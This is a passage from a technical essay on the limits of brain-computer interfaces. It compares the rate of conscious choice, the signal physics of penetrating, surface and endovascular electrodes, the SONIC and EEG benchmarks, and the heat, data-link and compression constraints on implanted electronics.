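The two sides are therefore counting different things, and both can be right. Zheng and Meister leave out the control needed to carry out a choice, while a count of all motor signals includes those the person didn't choose. Someone who wants to walk in an exoskeleton needs the omitted control, which either the implant or the exoskeleton's software has to supply. It matters much less for merging, because a person directing an AI has no reason to send it the signals that keep their body upright.

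Jiang describes how people can move quickly while making decisions slowly. Someone solving a Rubik's Cube decides only a few times a second which face to turn or which practised sequence to start. The spinal cord, trained habits, touch and the mechanics of the cube turn each decision into precise finger movements. An implant could read or replace much of this process without speeding up the next decision.

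### From decodable states to confirmed messages

More electrodes also let a decoder detect more of the brain activity that a person has not acted on or expressed. Jiang compares a high-bandwidth implant to a side channel, a computer security term for information that leaks out of a system while it works. Such an implant could pick up actions that the person later cancels, shifts of attention, and emotions that they have not put into words. These signals can improve prediction, but, like imagined words, they become a message only once the person confirms them.

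Interface capacity, decodable states and confirmed expression may therefore grow at different rates. Jiang attributes the limit on confirmed expression to attention, working memory and the fact that people make conscious choices one at a time. Better recordings can still help, because a person needs to make fewer selections when a decoder predicts well and corrects its own errors.

How much a user needs to confirm depends on which stage of speech production the decoder reads. A paralysed person who attempts to say a word has already decided to say it, so the word needs little further approval, but attempted words are unlikely to come much faster than speech. A decoder that read earlier stages might get ahead of speech, but it would include words that the person would have dropped. If the person then checked the text at the ordinary reading speed of 238 words a minute, confirmed output could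 not exceed about 4 words a second, or 16 bits/s at Bergey and DeDeo's 4 bits a word. Users could skip the check for routine messages, as people do with automatic replies, but they would then be delegating the choice to the software.

Jiang also offers an evolutionary reason to doubt that thought could run much faster than the body. As mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold in volume, but the frequencies of their main brain rhythms hardly changed. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki has suggested that the speed of muscles determines these frequencies, since muscles' basic proteins are similar across mammals and commands have to reach them on time. This argument is suggestive, but it concerns the timing of brain activity more than its content, since a rhythm of fixed frequency could in principle carry more bits per cycle.

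### How far behaviour can bound an implant

There is a fair amount of evidence that the hands and mouth are not holding back faster thought, although they could in theory be doing so, since every rate in the table depends on a body. In The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister said that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck, because perception runs at about the same rate as movement. *Professional or Amateur?* reports that signers produce about two signs a second, and that spoken and sign languages seem to convey meaning equally fast, as simultaneous interpreting suggests. Because the hands and vocal tract work very differently, a shared limit in the brain is the simpler explanation for the similar speeds, though languages may also have adapted to what listeners can follow.

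None of these tests completely excludes the effects of the body or memory. A cube competitor, for example, still has to move their eyes and store what they see. The rates of 30 to 50 bits/s for glimpses of objects suggest that short bursts can run well above the sustained rates. No known physical limit explains the bottleneck, since Zheng and Meister estimate that a single cortical neuron can transmit about 10 bits/s. Without a known mechanism, nobody can show that an implant would have to pass through the same bottleneck. Jiang therefore treats the speed of any hidden stream of plans or meanings as an empirical question.

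Behavioural data therefore set a fairly good upper limit on the speed of conscious choice, but hardly any limit on unconscious processing. An implant that let people send intended messages at several tens of bits per second would be consistent with this evidence. A rate of 100 bits/s would be twice the highest in the table, and 1,000 bits/s would require conscious choices to produce information 20 times as fast as in any task that Zheng and Meister surveyed.

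Jiang does not propose an experiment to look for such a stream, but one can be outlined. It would have to do more than decode what a person hears, since the sheep recordings already yielded over 200 bits/s about tones without any intended message. Suppose researchers trained a decoder to recognise 256 words from the brain activity of a person imagining them. The person would then memorise a second list of words, each randomly paired with one of the 256, and the decoder would not have the pairings. A computer would play words from the second list at increasing speed while the person thought of their partners. The decoder could not work out a partner from the word played, so each correct answer would represent log2(256), or 8 bits, that had passed through the person's memory. A rate of 100 bits/s would take about 12 correct answers a second, and the researchers could compare the measured rate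 with the person's best rate by voice or keyboard.

The experiment could also test confirmation by having the computer play some words in a different voice, to signal that the person should think of the partner but hold it back. If answers arrived at 100 bits/s but the decoder could not leave out the withheld ones, the stream would be faster but not under the person's control. If the rate stayed near 10 bits/s, the recording might be the limit, so the researchers would repeat the test with different numbers of channels. If extra channels made the decoder more accurate at slow speeds but did not raise the top speed, that would suggest the limit is the person.

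## How much each added electrode contributes: theory and animal recordings

An extra electrode helps a decoder only if it picks up something that the existing ones miss. Whether it does depends largely on its distance from the neurons, which determines how strong each neuron's signal is and how many other neurons' signals mix with it.

### Signals at a distance

A neuron's signal weakens roughly with the square of distance, so at 200 micrometres it is about a sixteenth as strong as at 50. In *Signal quality of simultaneously recorded endovascular, subdural and epidural signals are comparable*, John, Opie and colleagues (2018) estimate that an electrode has to be within about 200 micrometres of neurons to record even their merged spikes.

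Neurons also sit very close together. Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013), in *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording*, give a density of 92,000 per cubic millimetre for mouse cortex, or one neuron in every cube 22 micrometres wide. At that density, about 50 neurons lie within 50 micrometres of an electrode and about 3,000 within 200. Human cortex is less dense, and many neurons rarely fire. The nearest active ones also produce much larger spikes than the rest, so researchers can often tell a few neurons apart with a single penetrating electrode. Decoders may not need this separation, though. Trautmann and colleagues found in recordings from monkey motor cortex that combining the spikes of the neurons on each electrode only slightly distorted estimates of the whole population's activity.

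Field signals reach much farther, partly because of geometry. A thin shell of tissue at twice the distance holds four times as many neurons, each contributing a quarter as much. If those neurons fire independently, their signals partly cancel and the nearest shells dominate, but if their activity is synchronized, their signals add up and a distant shell contributes as much as a near one. The field signal therefore mainly reflects the synchronized activity of large groups of neurons.

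A surface contact 1 mm across has about 2 cubic millimetres of human cortex directly under it, containing tens of thousands of neurons. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech BCIs, calls high-gamma activity (70 to 150 Hz) a particularly informative part of the signal. This activity rises and falls with local firing, and decoders have used it to identify speech sounds and words. But surface contacts mainly sample the gyri, the exposed ridges of the cortex, and pick up much less from the cortex inside the folds.

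Endovascular contacts usually sit even farther from the brain. The Stentrode lies in the superior sagittal sinus, a large vein running front to back along the top of the brain. John and colleagues put the distance from a contact there to the brain at 260 to 680 micrometres, which is too far to detect spikes. The extra distance should also make each contact average over a wider patch of cortex.

### The capacity of one channel

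Shannon's capacity formula gives the most information that a noisy channel can carry, in bits per second:

C = B log2(1 + S/N)

Here B is bandwidth in its original engineering sense, the width in hertz of the frequency range the channel carries. S and N are the average power of the signal and the noise. Capacity grows in proportion to B but only with the logarithm of S/N. When signal and noise are equal, each hertz carries one bit per second. Carrying two bits per second in each hertz requires an S/N of 3, and carrying four requires 15.

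Paradromics reports a spike signal-to-noise ratio above 5 for its arrays in sheep, compared with 1.5 to 4 for older arrays in macaques. If this is a voltage ratio, as is usual for spikes, a ratio of 5 means a power ratio of 25. For a penetrating electrode that records a band 5,000 Hz wide, the formula then gives 5,000 × log2(26), or about 23,500 bits/s. But a neuron that fires five one-millisecond spikes a second is silent 99.5% of the time. Averaged over the full second, S/N is at most 0.125, and the capacity drops to about 850 bits/s.

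The neuron itself supplies even less information. Marblestone and colleagues calculate the entropy of its output from whether or not it spikes in each millisecond. At five spikes a second, the entropy is 45 bits/s, counting the exact timing of every spike as information. They also cite measurements in blowflies, where spike trains had an entropy of up to about 180 bits/s and carried up to about 90 bits/s about what the fly was seeing. In the worked example, the channel could carry almost 20 times the information the neuron produces, so recording a second neuron would help far more than recording the first with less noise.

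*Endovascular approaches to neural interfacing* (Landeira-Suquia, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Stentrode's first human trial provides a realistic bandwidth of 233 Hz for a field-potential channel. With an assumed signal-to-noise ratio of 3, the channel's capacity is 233 × log2(4), or 466 bits/s.

This calculation makes the field signal look misleadingly competitive with the spike channel. It counts all the recorded power as signal, but most of that power comes from brain activity unrelated to what the person is trying to do. If only 1% of the power related to the intended movement and the rest counted as noise, S/N would be about 0.01 and the capacity about 3 bits/s. The same correction applies to spikes, since a neuron can fire for reasons unrelated to the task. Shannon's formula also assumes the best possible code for the channel, but the brain did not evolve to encode information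 for an electrode.

### Why the total levels off

If 16 such field channels carried entirely separate signals, their capacities would add up to 16 × 466, or about 7,500 bits/s. If instead all 16 contacts recorded the same signal, each with independent noise, averaging them would raise S/N from 3 to 48, and the total capacity would be 233 × log2(49), or about 1,300 bits/s.

Even that is optimistic, because neighbouring contacts share much of their noise. Unrelated activity in the cortex reaches both of them, and averaging cannot remove it. If ρ is the correlation between the noise on any two contacts, averaging n of them leaves a fraction

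ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

of the original noise power. With ρ = 0.1, S/N can rise at most tenfold, however many contacts there are. The 16 contacts in the example would reach about 1,000 bits/s, and no number of additional ones could take the total past 1,150.

The levelling off is especially clear at the scalp, where the skull and skin blur the signals together. In *Information Capacity of EEG*, Rao (2025) simulated how activity in the cortex reaches the scalp electrodes used in electroencephalography (EEG). The information the electrodes carried about the cortex stopped growing at around 64 to 128 electrodes.

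Contacts therefore need to be far enough apart to record different things. The best spacing differs by route:

| Route | Useful spacing | Contacts per cm² | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetrating | about 0.4 mm | about 600 | Twice the 200-micrometre range for spikes |
| Surface | about 1.25 mm | 64 | Density at which movement decoding peaked |
| Endovascular | about 2.4 mm | about 17 | Resolution of the Stentrode in sheep |

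The figure for penetrating electrodes is a rule of thumb. At a spacing of 0.4 mm, the zones in which neighbouring electrodes can detect spikes just touch. Spacing contacts more closely would still help to tell neurons apart, and placing contacts at several depths would reach more neurons.

The surface figure comes from *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding*, which decoded movement from subsets of contacts at different densities within a fixed area. Accuracy rose with density, but with diminishing gains, and peaked at 64 channels per square centimetre in all three directions of movement. At that density, 1,000 contacts would cover about 16 square centimetres. Closer spacing might help with tasks that require finer distinctions, such as telling apart similar speech sounds.

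The endovascular figure allows a rough estimate of how many useful contacts one stent can hold. The human Stentrode measures 8 × 40 mm, according to *Emerging Neural Recording and Neurostimulation Technologies Based on Brain–Computer Interface*. Its surface is about 10 square centimetres, which would fit about 175 contacts spaced 2.4 mm apart. Many of these would face the skull instead of the brain, so the useful number is lower. Synchron could fit several times the present 16 contacts on the device, but thousands in the same vein would mostly record duplicate signals.

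### Recording through a vein wall

John and colleagues measured how much signal quality is lost by recording from inside a vein. They implanted six sheep with a stent array in the sagittal sinus and two flat arrays, one below and one above the dura, the tough membrane around the brain. The electrode contacts were 0.5 to 1 mm across. Three to four weeks later, they compared the frequency range of the signals from each array while the sheep were awake. They then anaesthetised the sheep, electrically stimulated a nerve in the leg, and measured how clearly each array picked up the brain's response.

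The three positions did not differ significantly in frequency range or signal-to-noise ratio. The stent recorded the weakest signals, but its noise was proportionally lower. A decoder detected the response about equally well from all three. The array under the dura had the best spatial resolution, but only below 25 Hz. The researchers suggest that scar tissue may have pushed the flat arrays away from the brain and reduced their advantage, while only a thin layer of cells grew over the stent.

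The result is encouraging for the endovascular route, but it doesn't show that the three positions are equivalent. With so few animals, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and some contacts under the dura clearly outperformed everything else. The decoder only had to detect a response to a nerve pulse, which is much simpler than identifying a word. The contacts were also too large and too far apart to reveal fine detail from any position. *Making a case for endovascular approaches for neural recording and stimulation* reviews a wider set of studies and also finds similar performance, with a slight advantage for electrodes under the dura. All these comparisons use field signals, so they provide little evidence about how a stent compares with penetrating electrodes.

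### Which veins a device can reach

To record more than a broad average, an endovascular device has to enter smaller veins that are closer to the neurons. The sagittal sinus lies within the dura, which averages 0.36 mm thick, while the walls of the veins on the cortex are almost ten times thinner. Landeira-Suquia and colleagues report that Iwata's team threaded wires into pigs' cortical veins as narrow as 0.5 mm and recorded clearer, more local signals than from the sinus, which is about 2 mm wide in pigs.

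The present Stentrode cannot enter vessels narrower than its delivery catheter, which is 1.33 mm across. A stent that is too large or stiff for its vessel can also do harm. Rats developed clots and tissue damage in one attempt to fit a miniature version into their sagittal sinus.

The course of the veins matters as much as their width. The sinus passes next to the part of the motor cortex that controls the legs, while the areas for the hand and face lie several centimetres to the side. John and colleagues note that the inner wall of each hemisphere, beside the sinus, still holds much information about movement. Landeira-Suquia and colleagues point out that vessels wider than 1 mm pass within 1 cm of many targets, including deep ones that surface arrays cannot reach. But spikes can be recorded from at most 200 micrometres away. At 1 cm, which is 50 times farther, a neuron's signal would be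 2,500 times weaker.

In 2023, researchers showed that a much finer probe could record the spikes of single neurons in rats from inside a blood vessel. The probe was a polymer mesh with struts 0.8 micrometres thick and 16 platinum contacts, each 80 micrometres across. They used a microcatheter and a flow of saline to carry it into vessels less than 100 micrometres wide, and after 28 days they found no significant immune response or thickening of the vessel wall. John and colleagues had suggested that such recordings would need contacts smaller than 50 micrometres, so the thin vessel wall seems to have mattered more than contact size.

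A later probe was designed for use in sheep, whose brain vessels are more like those of humans. *Multi‐Channel Neural Interface for Neural Recording and Neuromodulation* describes a polyimide strip 50 mm long and 5 micrometres thick, with 30 contacts spread over about 1.2 mm. The delivery system includes a needle to puncture the vessel wall, and the developers chose veins because their low pressure reduces the risk of bleeding. The contacts are about 40 micrometres apart, so the probe samples one tiny spot in detail. Covering the hand or speech area would take many probes, each steered into a separate vein.

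Pancaldi, Dirix and colleagues (2020), in *Flow driven robotic navigation of microengineered endovascular probes*, write that much of the brain's vasculature remains out of reach because there is no suitable way to steer probes to it. Their solution is to let the blood flow pull a flexible, tethered probe through winding vessels. If this works in people, the endovascular route could eventually record spikes without opening the skull. It is much less certain that it could do so at hundreds of sites, because each probe would occupy part of a vessel that supplies the brain with blood.

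### Does recording more neurons keep helping?

As more electrodes are added, penetrating electrodes can keep reaching new neurons for much longer than the other routes, but those neurons may only provide information the decoder already has. Suppose each neuron gives a rough, independent estimate of how fast the person wants the cursor to move sideways. Averaging n estimates divides the error by the square root of n, so four times as many neurons halve the error and add one bit of precision.

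Going from 1,000 neurons to a million would therefore add about 5 bits, or 10 bits for the two directions of a cursor. At one selection a second, this would raise a score of 11 bits/s to about 21, provided the person could aim that precisely. A cleaner signal might also allow faster selections. Larger gains would require decoding more movements at once, such as those of ten fingers or of the tongue and lips.

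The number of separate things the motor cortex represents therefore matters. Neuroscientists often study this by measuring dimensionality, the number of independent patterns needed to describe how the recorded neurons vary together. If 1,000 neurons always rose and fell in unison, one pattern would describe them all.

*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) argues that the task limits this number. A monkey that only reaches in a few directions gives its motor cortex a small range of states to pass through. If activity changes smoothly from one reach to the next, the number of patterns cannot exceed a quantity called the neuronal task complexity (NTC), however many neurons the cortex has. To capture the patterns with a fractional error of ε, researchers need to record roughly

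M ≥ (1/ε) K log(NTC)

neurons, where K is the number of parameters that describe the task, such as direction and time. The total number of neurons in the cortex does not appear in the formula. Halving the error doubles M, but so does squaring the complexity of the task, which is a far bigger change. On this theory, a modest number of electrodes should be enough for simple movements.

Neuralink has since tested this with larger recordings. *The curse of dimensionality in motor cortex*, a preprint that Neuralink's *Updates* page lists under 26 January 2026, found that the measured dimensionality in four animals kept rising with the number of recorded neurons, up to 1,000 electrodes. The researchers measured it with principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation without using information about the movement. Making the movements more complex changed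 the result relatively little.

In the same preprint, decoders that worked from the largest patterns improved only modestly as electrodes were added. Decoders trained on the movements gained more from the extra electrodes and separated the brain's states more clearly. With 1,000 electrodes, they could decode reaches accurately from less than 0.1% of the total variation.

These results support adding electrodes, because useful information about movement can be in patterns too small to detect with fewer electrodes. But they don't show that the information grows as fast as the dimensionality. Noise that only one electrode picks up counts as a new pattern, so the measured dimensionality would rise somewhat even if the new electrodes recorded nothing useful. And if less than a thousandth of the variation is enough to decode a reach, most of what the electrodes record reflects something other than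 the reach.

Noise probably isn't the whole explanation. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) counted only patterns that could be measured reliably, and still found that dimensionality rose as a power law with the number of neurons in worms, zebrafish and mice. Dimensionality stayed well below the number of neurons, at about 30 patterns in the worm and hundreds in the zebrafish. In another experiment, researchers imaged a million neurons across the mouse cortex and found that half of the variation lay in 16 patterns related to behaviour, but the total number of patterns kept growing with the number of neurons.

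Many different patterns of brain activity can also produce a very simple output. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* describes monkeys performing a task with one external degree of freedom, the force they produced. The researchers recorded 1,257 neurons in one animal and 864 in the other, and found high-dimensional activity in the motor cortex. Muscle activity was much simpler and mostly followed the force. An implant with enough electrodes could have recorded all of the patterns in the motor cortex, but the monkeys were still controlling only force.

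*Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?* (Perich, 2026) compares neural activity to an origami crane. The sheet of paper is two-dimensional, but the folded crane takes up three dimensions, and both descriptions are useful. Similarly, a few intended quantities can produce neural activity with many dimensions. Counting those dimensions doesn't show how many quantities the person can choose independently, or how often.

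Experiments with two macaques also provide direct evidence that neurons overlap in what they convey. Researchers built a decoder that used information about how the neural population had behaved when the array was healthy. After about 60% of the electrodes were lost, this decoder controlled a cursor better than standard decoders did. The neurons still being recorded must still have carried part of the information from those no longer recorded.

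### What SONIC measures

The SONIC benchmark supplies information from outside, as sound, so the result does not depend on how much an animal can intend. According to Paradromics, its array had electrodes 40 micrometres wide that reached 1.5 mm into the sheep's auditory cortex. The auditory cortex suits this test because it responds quickly to sound and different places in it respond best to different pitches. The researchers used tones between 2 and 27 kHz, choosing frequencies to match where each animal's electrodes sat. The information rate peaked with tones about 10 milliseconds long.

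They then calculated the mutual information between the tones they had played and the tones the decoder predicted:

I = Σ p(x, y) log2 [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is how often tone x was played and the decoder output y, while p(x) and p(y) are how often each occurred overall. The result ranges from zero, if the decoder guesses at random, to the full entropy of the tones, if it makes no errors. Multiplying the result by the number of tones per second gives the information rate.

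Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2025) report in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* that the two sheep averaged 201.9 and 230.1 bits/s in test sessions about nine to ten months after implantation. The tones lasted 10 milliseconds with no gaps between them, so 200 bits/s is 2 bits per tone, equivalent to an error-free choice among four. Averaged over 421 channels, that is about half a bit per second per channel. The rate fell when Perkins and colleagues removed channels at random, so the added electrodes contributed.

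The decoder reached this rate with a delay of 56 milliseconds: 45 from waiting for enough of the brain's response to each tone, 5 from filtering, 5 from grouping the data into time bins and about 1 from the measurement. This total excludes the roughly 20 milliseconds the sound took to produce a response in the cortex. A much shorter wait cut the total delay to 11 milliseconds and still kept the rate above 100 bits/s, according to *SONIC*. A delay that short would be very useful for speech, because speakers need to hear their own voice without a noticeable lag.

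The figure is much lower when the tones encode a message, as a demonstration in Paradromics' *Think Fast* shows. The researchers encoded each character of a text as five tones, to make errors rare, and played the sequence to a sheep. The decoder recovered the text at about the speed of a skilled reader. If each tone lasted 10 milliseconds, that was 20 characters a second, or about 20 bits/s at Shannon's estimate of one bit per character of English.

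Even those 20 bits/s measure information that the researchers, not the sheep, supplied by playing tones. The researchers also knew when each tone began, whereas a decoder for a person who wants to say something has to work out both when an intention begins and what it is. The brain areas that plan speech or movement may also change state much more slowly than the auditory cortex does in response to 100 tones a second. Paradromics cautions that performance on SONIC cannot be expected to carry over directly to other applications.

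The benchmark is still a good test of hardware. Paradromics argues that it can reveal a failing array before a cursor user would notice any change, because its ceiling is far above that of cursor control. It could also settle some of the disagreement about the three routes. Perkins and colleagues estimate about 10 bits/s for surface arrays and 1 bit/s for endovascular devices, but they compare these with a rate for sheep listening to tones. Playing the same tones to sheep with each kind of implant would be a much fairer comparison.

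Higher scores will probably need richer sounds as well as more channels, and Perkins and colleagues list chords and natural sounds among their next steps. At 100 tones a second, reaching 1,000 bits/s would require the decoder to pick each tone without error from about 1,000 possibilities. A megabit per second would require extracting 10,000 bits from every 10 milliseconds of sound, and it is hard to imagine the auditory cortex representing that much.

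### Sixty-one bits per second from the scalp

A scalp-EEG experiment shows how much a stimulus-decoding rate and a usable rate can differ in people. In *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Ming, Pei and colleagues, 2025), 15 healthy volunteers looked at a screen with 40 flickering squares. Each square flickered at its own frequency, between 8 and 15.8 Hz, and activity in the visual cortex followed the rhythm of the square the person looked at. The researchers recorded this activity through 66 electrodes at the back of the head. They could also give each square up to five points to look at, for a total of up to 200 targets.

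With 40 targets and only 40 milliseconds of data per choice, the decoder extracted 61 bits/s, or about 2.4 bits per choice. This is nearly a third of the SONIC rate, without surgery, but it leaves out the half second that each person had to find the next target. Including that time lowers the rate to about 4.5 bits/s. SONIC's rate is more realistic in this respect, because the tones came in rapid sequences. When ten of the volunteers used the system live, with longer flicker times and settings chosen for each person, they averaged 7.9 bits/s.

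The experiment also measured how much extra electrodes contributed. The table shows the best average rates in the recorded data, including the time for eye movements. The number of targets was chosen to suit each person.

| Electrodes | Rate (bits/s) | Gain per added electrode (bits/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.3 | – |
| 21 | 7.2 | 0.08 |
| 32 | 7.7 | 0.04 |
| 66 | 8.1 | 0.01 |

The last 34 electrodes together added less than the first 12 extra ones, partly because scalp electrodes record overlapping signals, as Rao's simulation would suggest. Eye movements also limit the gain. If each choice takes 0.5 seconds for the eye movement plus 0.2 seconds of flicker, even a perfect decoder with 80 targets could not exceed about 9 bits/s.

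These rates are surprisingly close to those of implants. With 80 targets, the volunteers averaged 92.6% accuracy in the recorded data, which is about 7.7 bits/s under Neuralink's stricter formula, or two thirds of the company's 2026 record. The comparison favors the scalp system, because the volunteers rested their heads on a support, stared at flickering squares and selected targets with their eyes. An eye tracker could have detected where they were looking without recording from the brain. An implant in the motor cortex doesn't depend on gaze in this way, so it can help people who have lost control of their eyes, and other users can look where they like.

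## Limits set by heat, data links and chip design

Each recording channel needs power to amplify its signal, digitise it and send it out of the head, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. If the electronics sit next to the brain, an implant can reach the safe limit on heat long before it runs out of room for electrodes.

### From one degree to ten milliwatts

Sen and colleagues follow the rule that an implant should not warm neural tissue by more than about 1 °C for long. They estimate that a device of a few cubic centimetres can use about 70 mW within this limit. Blood carries heat away from the brain, but its flow varies, so they halve the figure to 35 mW for the whole implant to cover the worst case. The radio typically uses about a third of that, roughly 10 mW, and the amplifiers, converters, processors and any stimulation circuits share the rest.

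*MINDFUL* (Eichler, Gilhotra and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the limit by area, at 40 mW per square centimetre of implant in contact with the brain, so 70 mW requires 1.75 square centimetres. Area matters because a small chip concentrates its heat. HALO, a processor for 96 channels, uses only about 15 mW, but it releases that heat from one square millimetre, at almost 40 times the limit.

Neither rule sets a sharp limit. Eichler and colleagues say preliminary studies suggest an upper limit of 1 to 2 °C, and that prolonged mild heating needs more research. The budget could roughly double or halve as understanding improves, but the radios differ by much more than that.

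### What it costs to send a bit

The power a radio needs is the data rate times the energy per bit. Bluetooth Low Energy, which the N1 uses, takes about 10 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per bit, so a 10 mW budget allows

10 mW ÷ 10 nJ per bit = 1 Mbit/s

This is why the N1 can send out so little of what it records. Neuralink's compression challenge sets a similar limit. Compression and the radio together must use less than 10 mW, and compression must take less than a millisecond.

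Sen and colleagues' main example is an implant with 10,000 channels, each sampled 4,000 times a second at 12 bits, which produces 480 Mbit/s. The table shows the radio power that this implant, the N1 and three versions of a million-channel implant would need. A picojoule (pJ) is a thousandth of a nanojoule.

| Channels | Samples per second × bits | Raw data rate | Power at 10 nJ/bit | Power at 10 pJ/bit | Power at 1 pJ/bit |
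|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 (N1) | 20,000 × 10 | 205 Mbit/s | 2 W | 2 mW | 0.2 mW |
| 10,000 | 4,000 × 12 | 480 Mbit/s | 4.8 W | 4.8 mW | 0.48 mW |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 × 10 | 10 Gbit/s | 100 W | 100 mW | 10 mW |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 × 12 | 48 Gbit/s | 480 W | 480 mW | 48 mW |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 × 10 | 200 Gbit/s | 2,000 W | 2 W | 200 mW |

With Bluetooth, the 10,000-channel implant would need 4.8 W for its radio alone, nearly 70 times the power limit for the whole device. With a data link that used 10 pJ per bit, the implant would stay within that limit.

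Whether an implant could transmit a million channels depends on the sampling rate. Sen and colleagues' figure of about 10 Gbit/s assumes 1,000 samples a second per channel. Because a converter has to sample at least twice as fast as the highest frequency it captures, their implant would record field signals up to 500 Hz but miss the shape of spikes. Sampling a million channels at the N1's rate would produce 20 times as much data, about 200 Gbit/s, and even at 1 pJ per bit the radio would use nearly three times the 70 mW limit. One link could not carry that much data either. The highest Shannon capacity Sen and colleagues calculate for several kinds of link is about 28 Gbit/s, through a centimetre of tissue.

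### Wider links

Shannon's capacity formula applies to radios as well as recording channels. It shows that raising a radio's data rate takes less power with a wider frequency band than with a stronger signal in the same band. A radio sending one bit per second in each hertz can send eight times as much data with eight times the power if its band is eight times as wide, but it needs 255 times the power if the band stays the same.

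Eichler and colleagues scaled published designs for implanted chips to 1,024 channels, then packed more bits into each transmitted symbol while keeping the antenna and frequency band fixed. Transmitters of this kind for medical devices reach about 15% of the ideal efficiency. At 20%, a realistic near-term target, the chips could stream raw data from about twice as many channels on average. At 100%, they could stream from four times as many.

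Ultra-wideband transmitters avoid that ceiling by sending very short pulses spread over several gigahertz. One in Sen and colleagues' survey sent 1.2 Gbit/s through 15 mm of meat at 6 pJ per bit, or 7.2 mW in total. It could therefore carry all the raw data from the 10,000-channel implant within the 10 mW budget.

But some of these fast links make too many errors. Sen and colleagues estimate that raw spike recordings can tolerate an error rate of between one bit in a million and one in 10,000. Several of the ultra-wideband transmitters they list made about one error in 1,000 bits, although the 1.2 Gbit/s transmitter made fewer than one in 200,000.

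An implant can save more power by reflecting a radio signal from outside the head instead of generating its own, a method called backscatter. One such chip sends 200 Mbit/s at 0.67 pJ per bit. But backscatter makes reception harder, because the receiver has to pick out a faint reflection from a much stronger signal. *Advancing Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2026) describes a bench test of a backscatter link that reached 24 Mbit/s and could also supply an implant with up to 35 mW. In one sample taken across a 3 cm gap, about three bits in 1,000 were wrong, more than 30 times the highest error rate that Sen and colleagues consider tolerable.

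Sen and colleagues also recommend sending signals as electric fields through the tissue. A company Sen founded sells this kind of link for the body and supported the review. But in the review's calculations, ultra-wideband has several times the capacity of such a link, so the commercial interest doesn't seem to have determined the result.

### Why lossless compression stops near tenfold

If the link can't carry all the data the implant records, the implant has to send less. Lossless compression can only help so much because it must also preserve background noise, some of which comes from the random thermal motion of charges in the electrodes and circuits.

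If the noise has a standard deviation of one step of a 10-bit converter, its entropy alone is about 2.1 bits per sample. Lossless compression then could not shrink the data more than about 4.8-fold, even if the brain's signal were perfectly predictable. Tenfold compression would require the noise to contribute less than one bit per sample, which means a standard deviation below half a step. A coarser converter would achieve this, but only by discarding detail before compression.

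imec, a Belgian research institute, reports tenfold compression with a new telemetry chip, which is about where Sen and colleagues put the limit. Tenfold would still be useful. It would cut the 10,000-channel implant's output to 48 Mbit/s, which would fit the 10 mW budget at about 200 pJ per bit. It would also make errors more serious, because one wrong bit in a compressed stream can corrupt many samples. Sen and colleagues put the tolerable rate for compressed data at about one error in a billion, and the error-correcting codes that achieve this can add 10 to 15% to the data.

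### What spike detection throws away

Lossy methods reduce the data by 100 to 10,000 times. The simplest is to detect spikes on the chip and transmit only their times. Marblestone and colleagues allow 10 to 20 bits for each spike's time-stamp. At five spikes a second and 20 bits each, a neuron would need 100 bits/s, compared with 200,000 bits/s for a raw N1 channel.

Twenty bits are enough to identify one neuron among a million. If the implant sends each spike as it happens, the arrival time serves as the time-stamp and takes no extra bits. A million neurons each firing five times a second would then need about 100 Mbit/s, which an animal implant's radio can already carry.

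Spike detection loses a lot of scientific information. The losses listed by Sen and colleagues include brief high-frequency bursts called ripples, relationships between fast and slow rhythms, and spike shapes that help identify types of neuron. If a chip is built to discard a signal, nobody can use its recordings to find out whether that signal would have helped.

The implant could even run the decoder itself and send only the result out of the head. Eichler and colleagues tested this idea with two neural networks that turn surface recordings into speech sounds. They counted only the circuits that multiply and add, so their power estimates are lower bounds. The chips that could run the networks at all reached the power budget at about 1,800 channels with one network and 1,400 with the other. Running the first layers on the implant and the rest on a wearable device helped one network by about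 20% but did not help the other. Even with that split and more advanced transistors, a 4,096-channel implant could run a network only 37% of the full size.

These results assume that the network gets both wider and deeper as channels increase. Simpler decoders need far less computation. A linear decoder that turns 1,024 channels into two cursor speeds 50 times a second needs about 100,000 multiplications a second, while one of Eichler and colleagues' multiplying circuits can do 500 million a second on 0.05 mW. An implant could therefore easily decode cursor movements, but decoding speech on the implant is much harder.

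### Moving the electronics away from the brain

Developers can also avoid the heat limit by moving the parts that use the most power away from the brain. Precision Neuroscience runs wires from its surface film to a receiver mounted outside the skull. Synchron's Stentrode has a lead to a transmitter in the chest. That lead suits the Stentrode's 16 electrodes, but one with thousands of separate wires would be hard to thread through a vein.

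Research implants have long used cables that plug into a connector on the head. In *Home Use of a Percutaneous Wireless Intracortical Brain-Computer Interface*, Simeral, Hosman and colleagues (2021) replaced the cable with a wireless transmitter, which let people with tetraplegia use penetrating arrays at home. The radio is outside the body, so it can use far more power than an implant. But the connector still passes through the skin, and Eichler and colleagues exclude such designs from their projections because wires through the skin risk infection and restrict movement.

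Wiring also limits the number of channels. According to *Distributed implantable microchips as wireless networks for neural sensing and stimulation* (2026), the Utah array, a widely used grid of silicon needles, is hard to enlarge because of surgery and the complexity of running wires through the skull. The paper proposes instead a network of many tiny chips, each with its own wireless link.

### Amplifiers set a tighter limit than the radio

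Even if the radio used no power, the amplifiers and converters would still need some. According to Eichler and colleagues' figures, a 1,024-channel Neuralink chip has an area of 20 square millimetres and gives off 39 mW of heat per square centimetre, just under their limit. That is 7.8 mW in total, or about 7.6 microwatts per channel. At that rate, a million channels would use 7.6 W. To fit them into the 25 mW that Sen and colleagues allow for everything except the radio, engineers would have to cut the power per channel about 300-fold.

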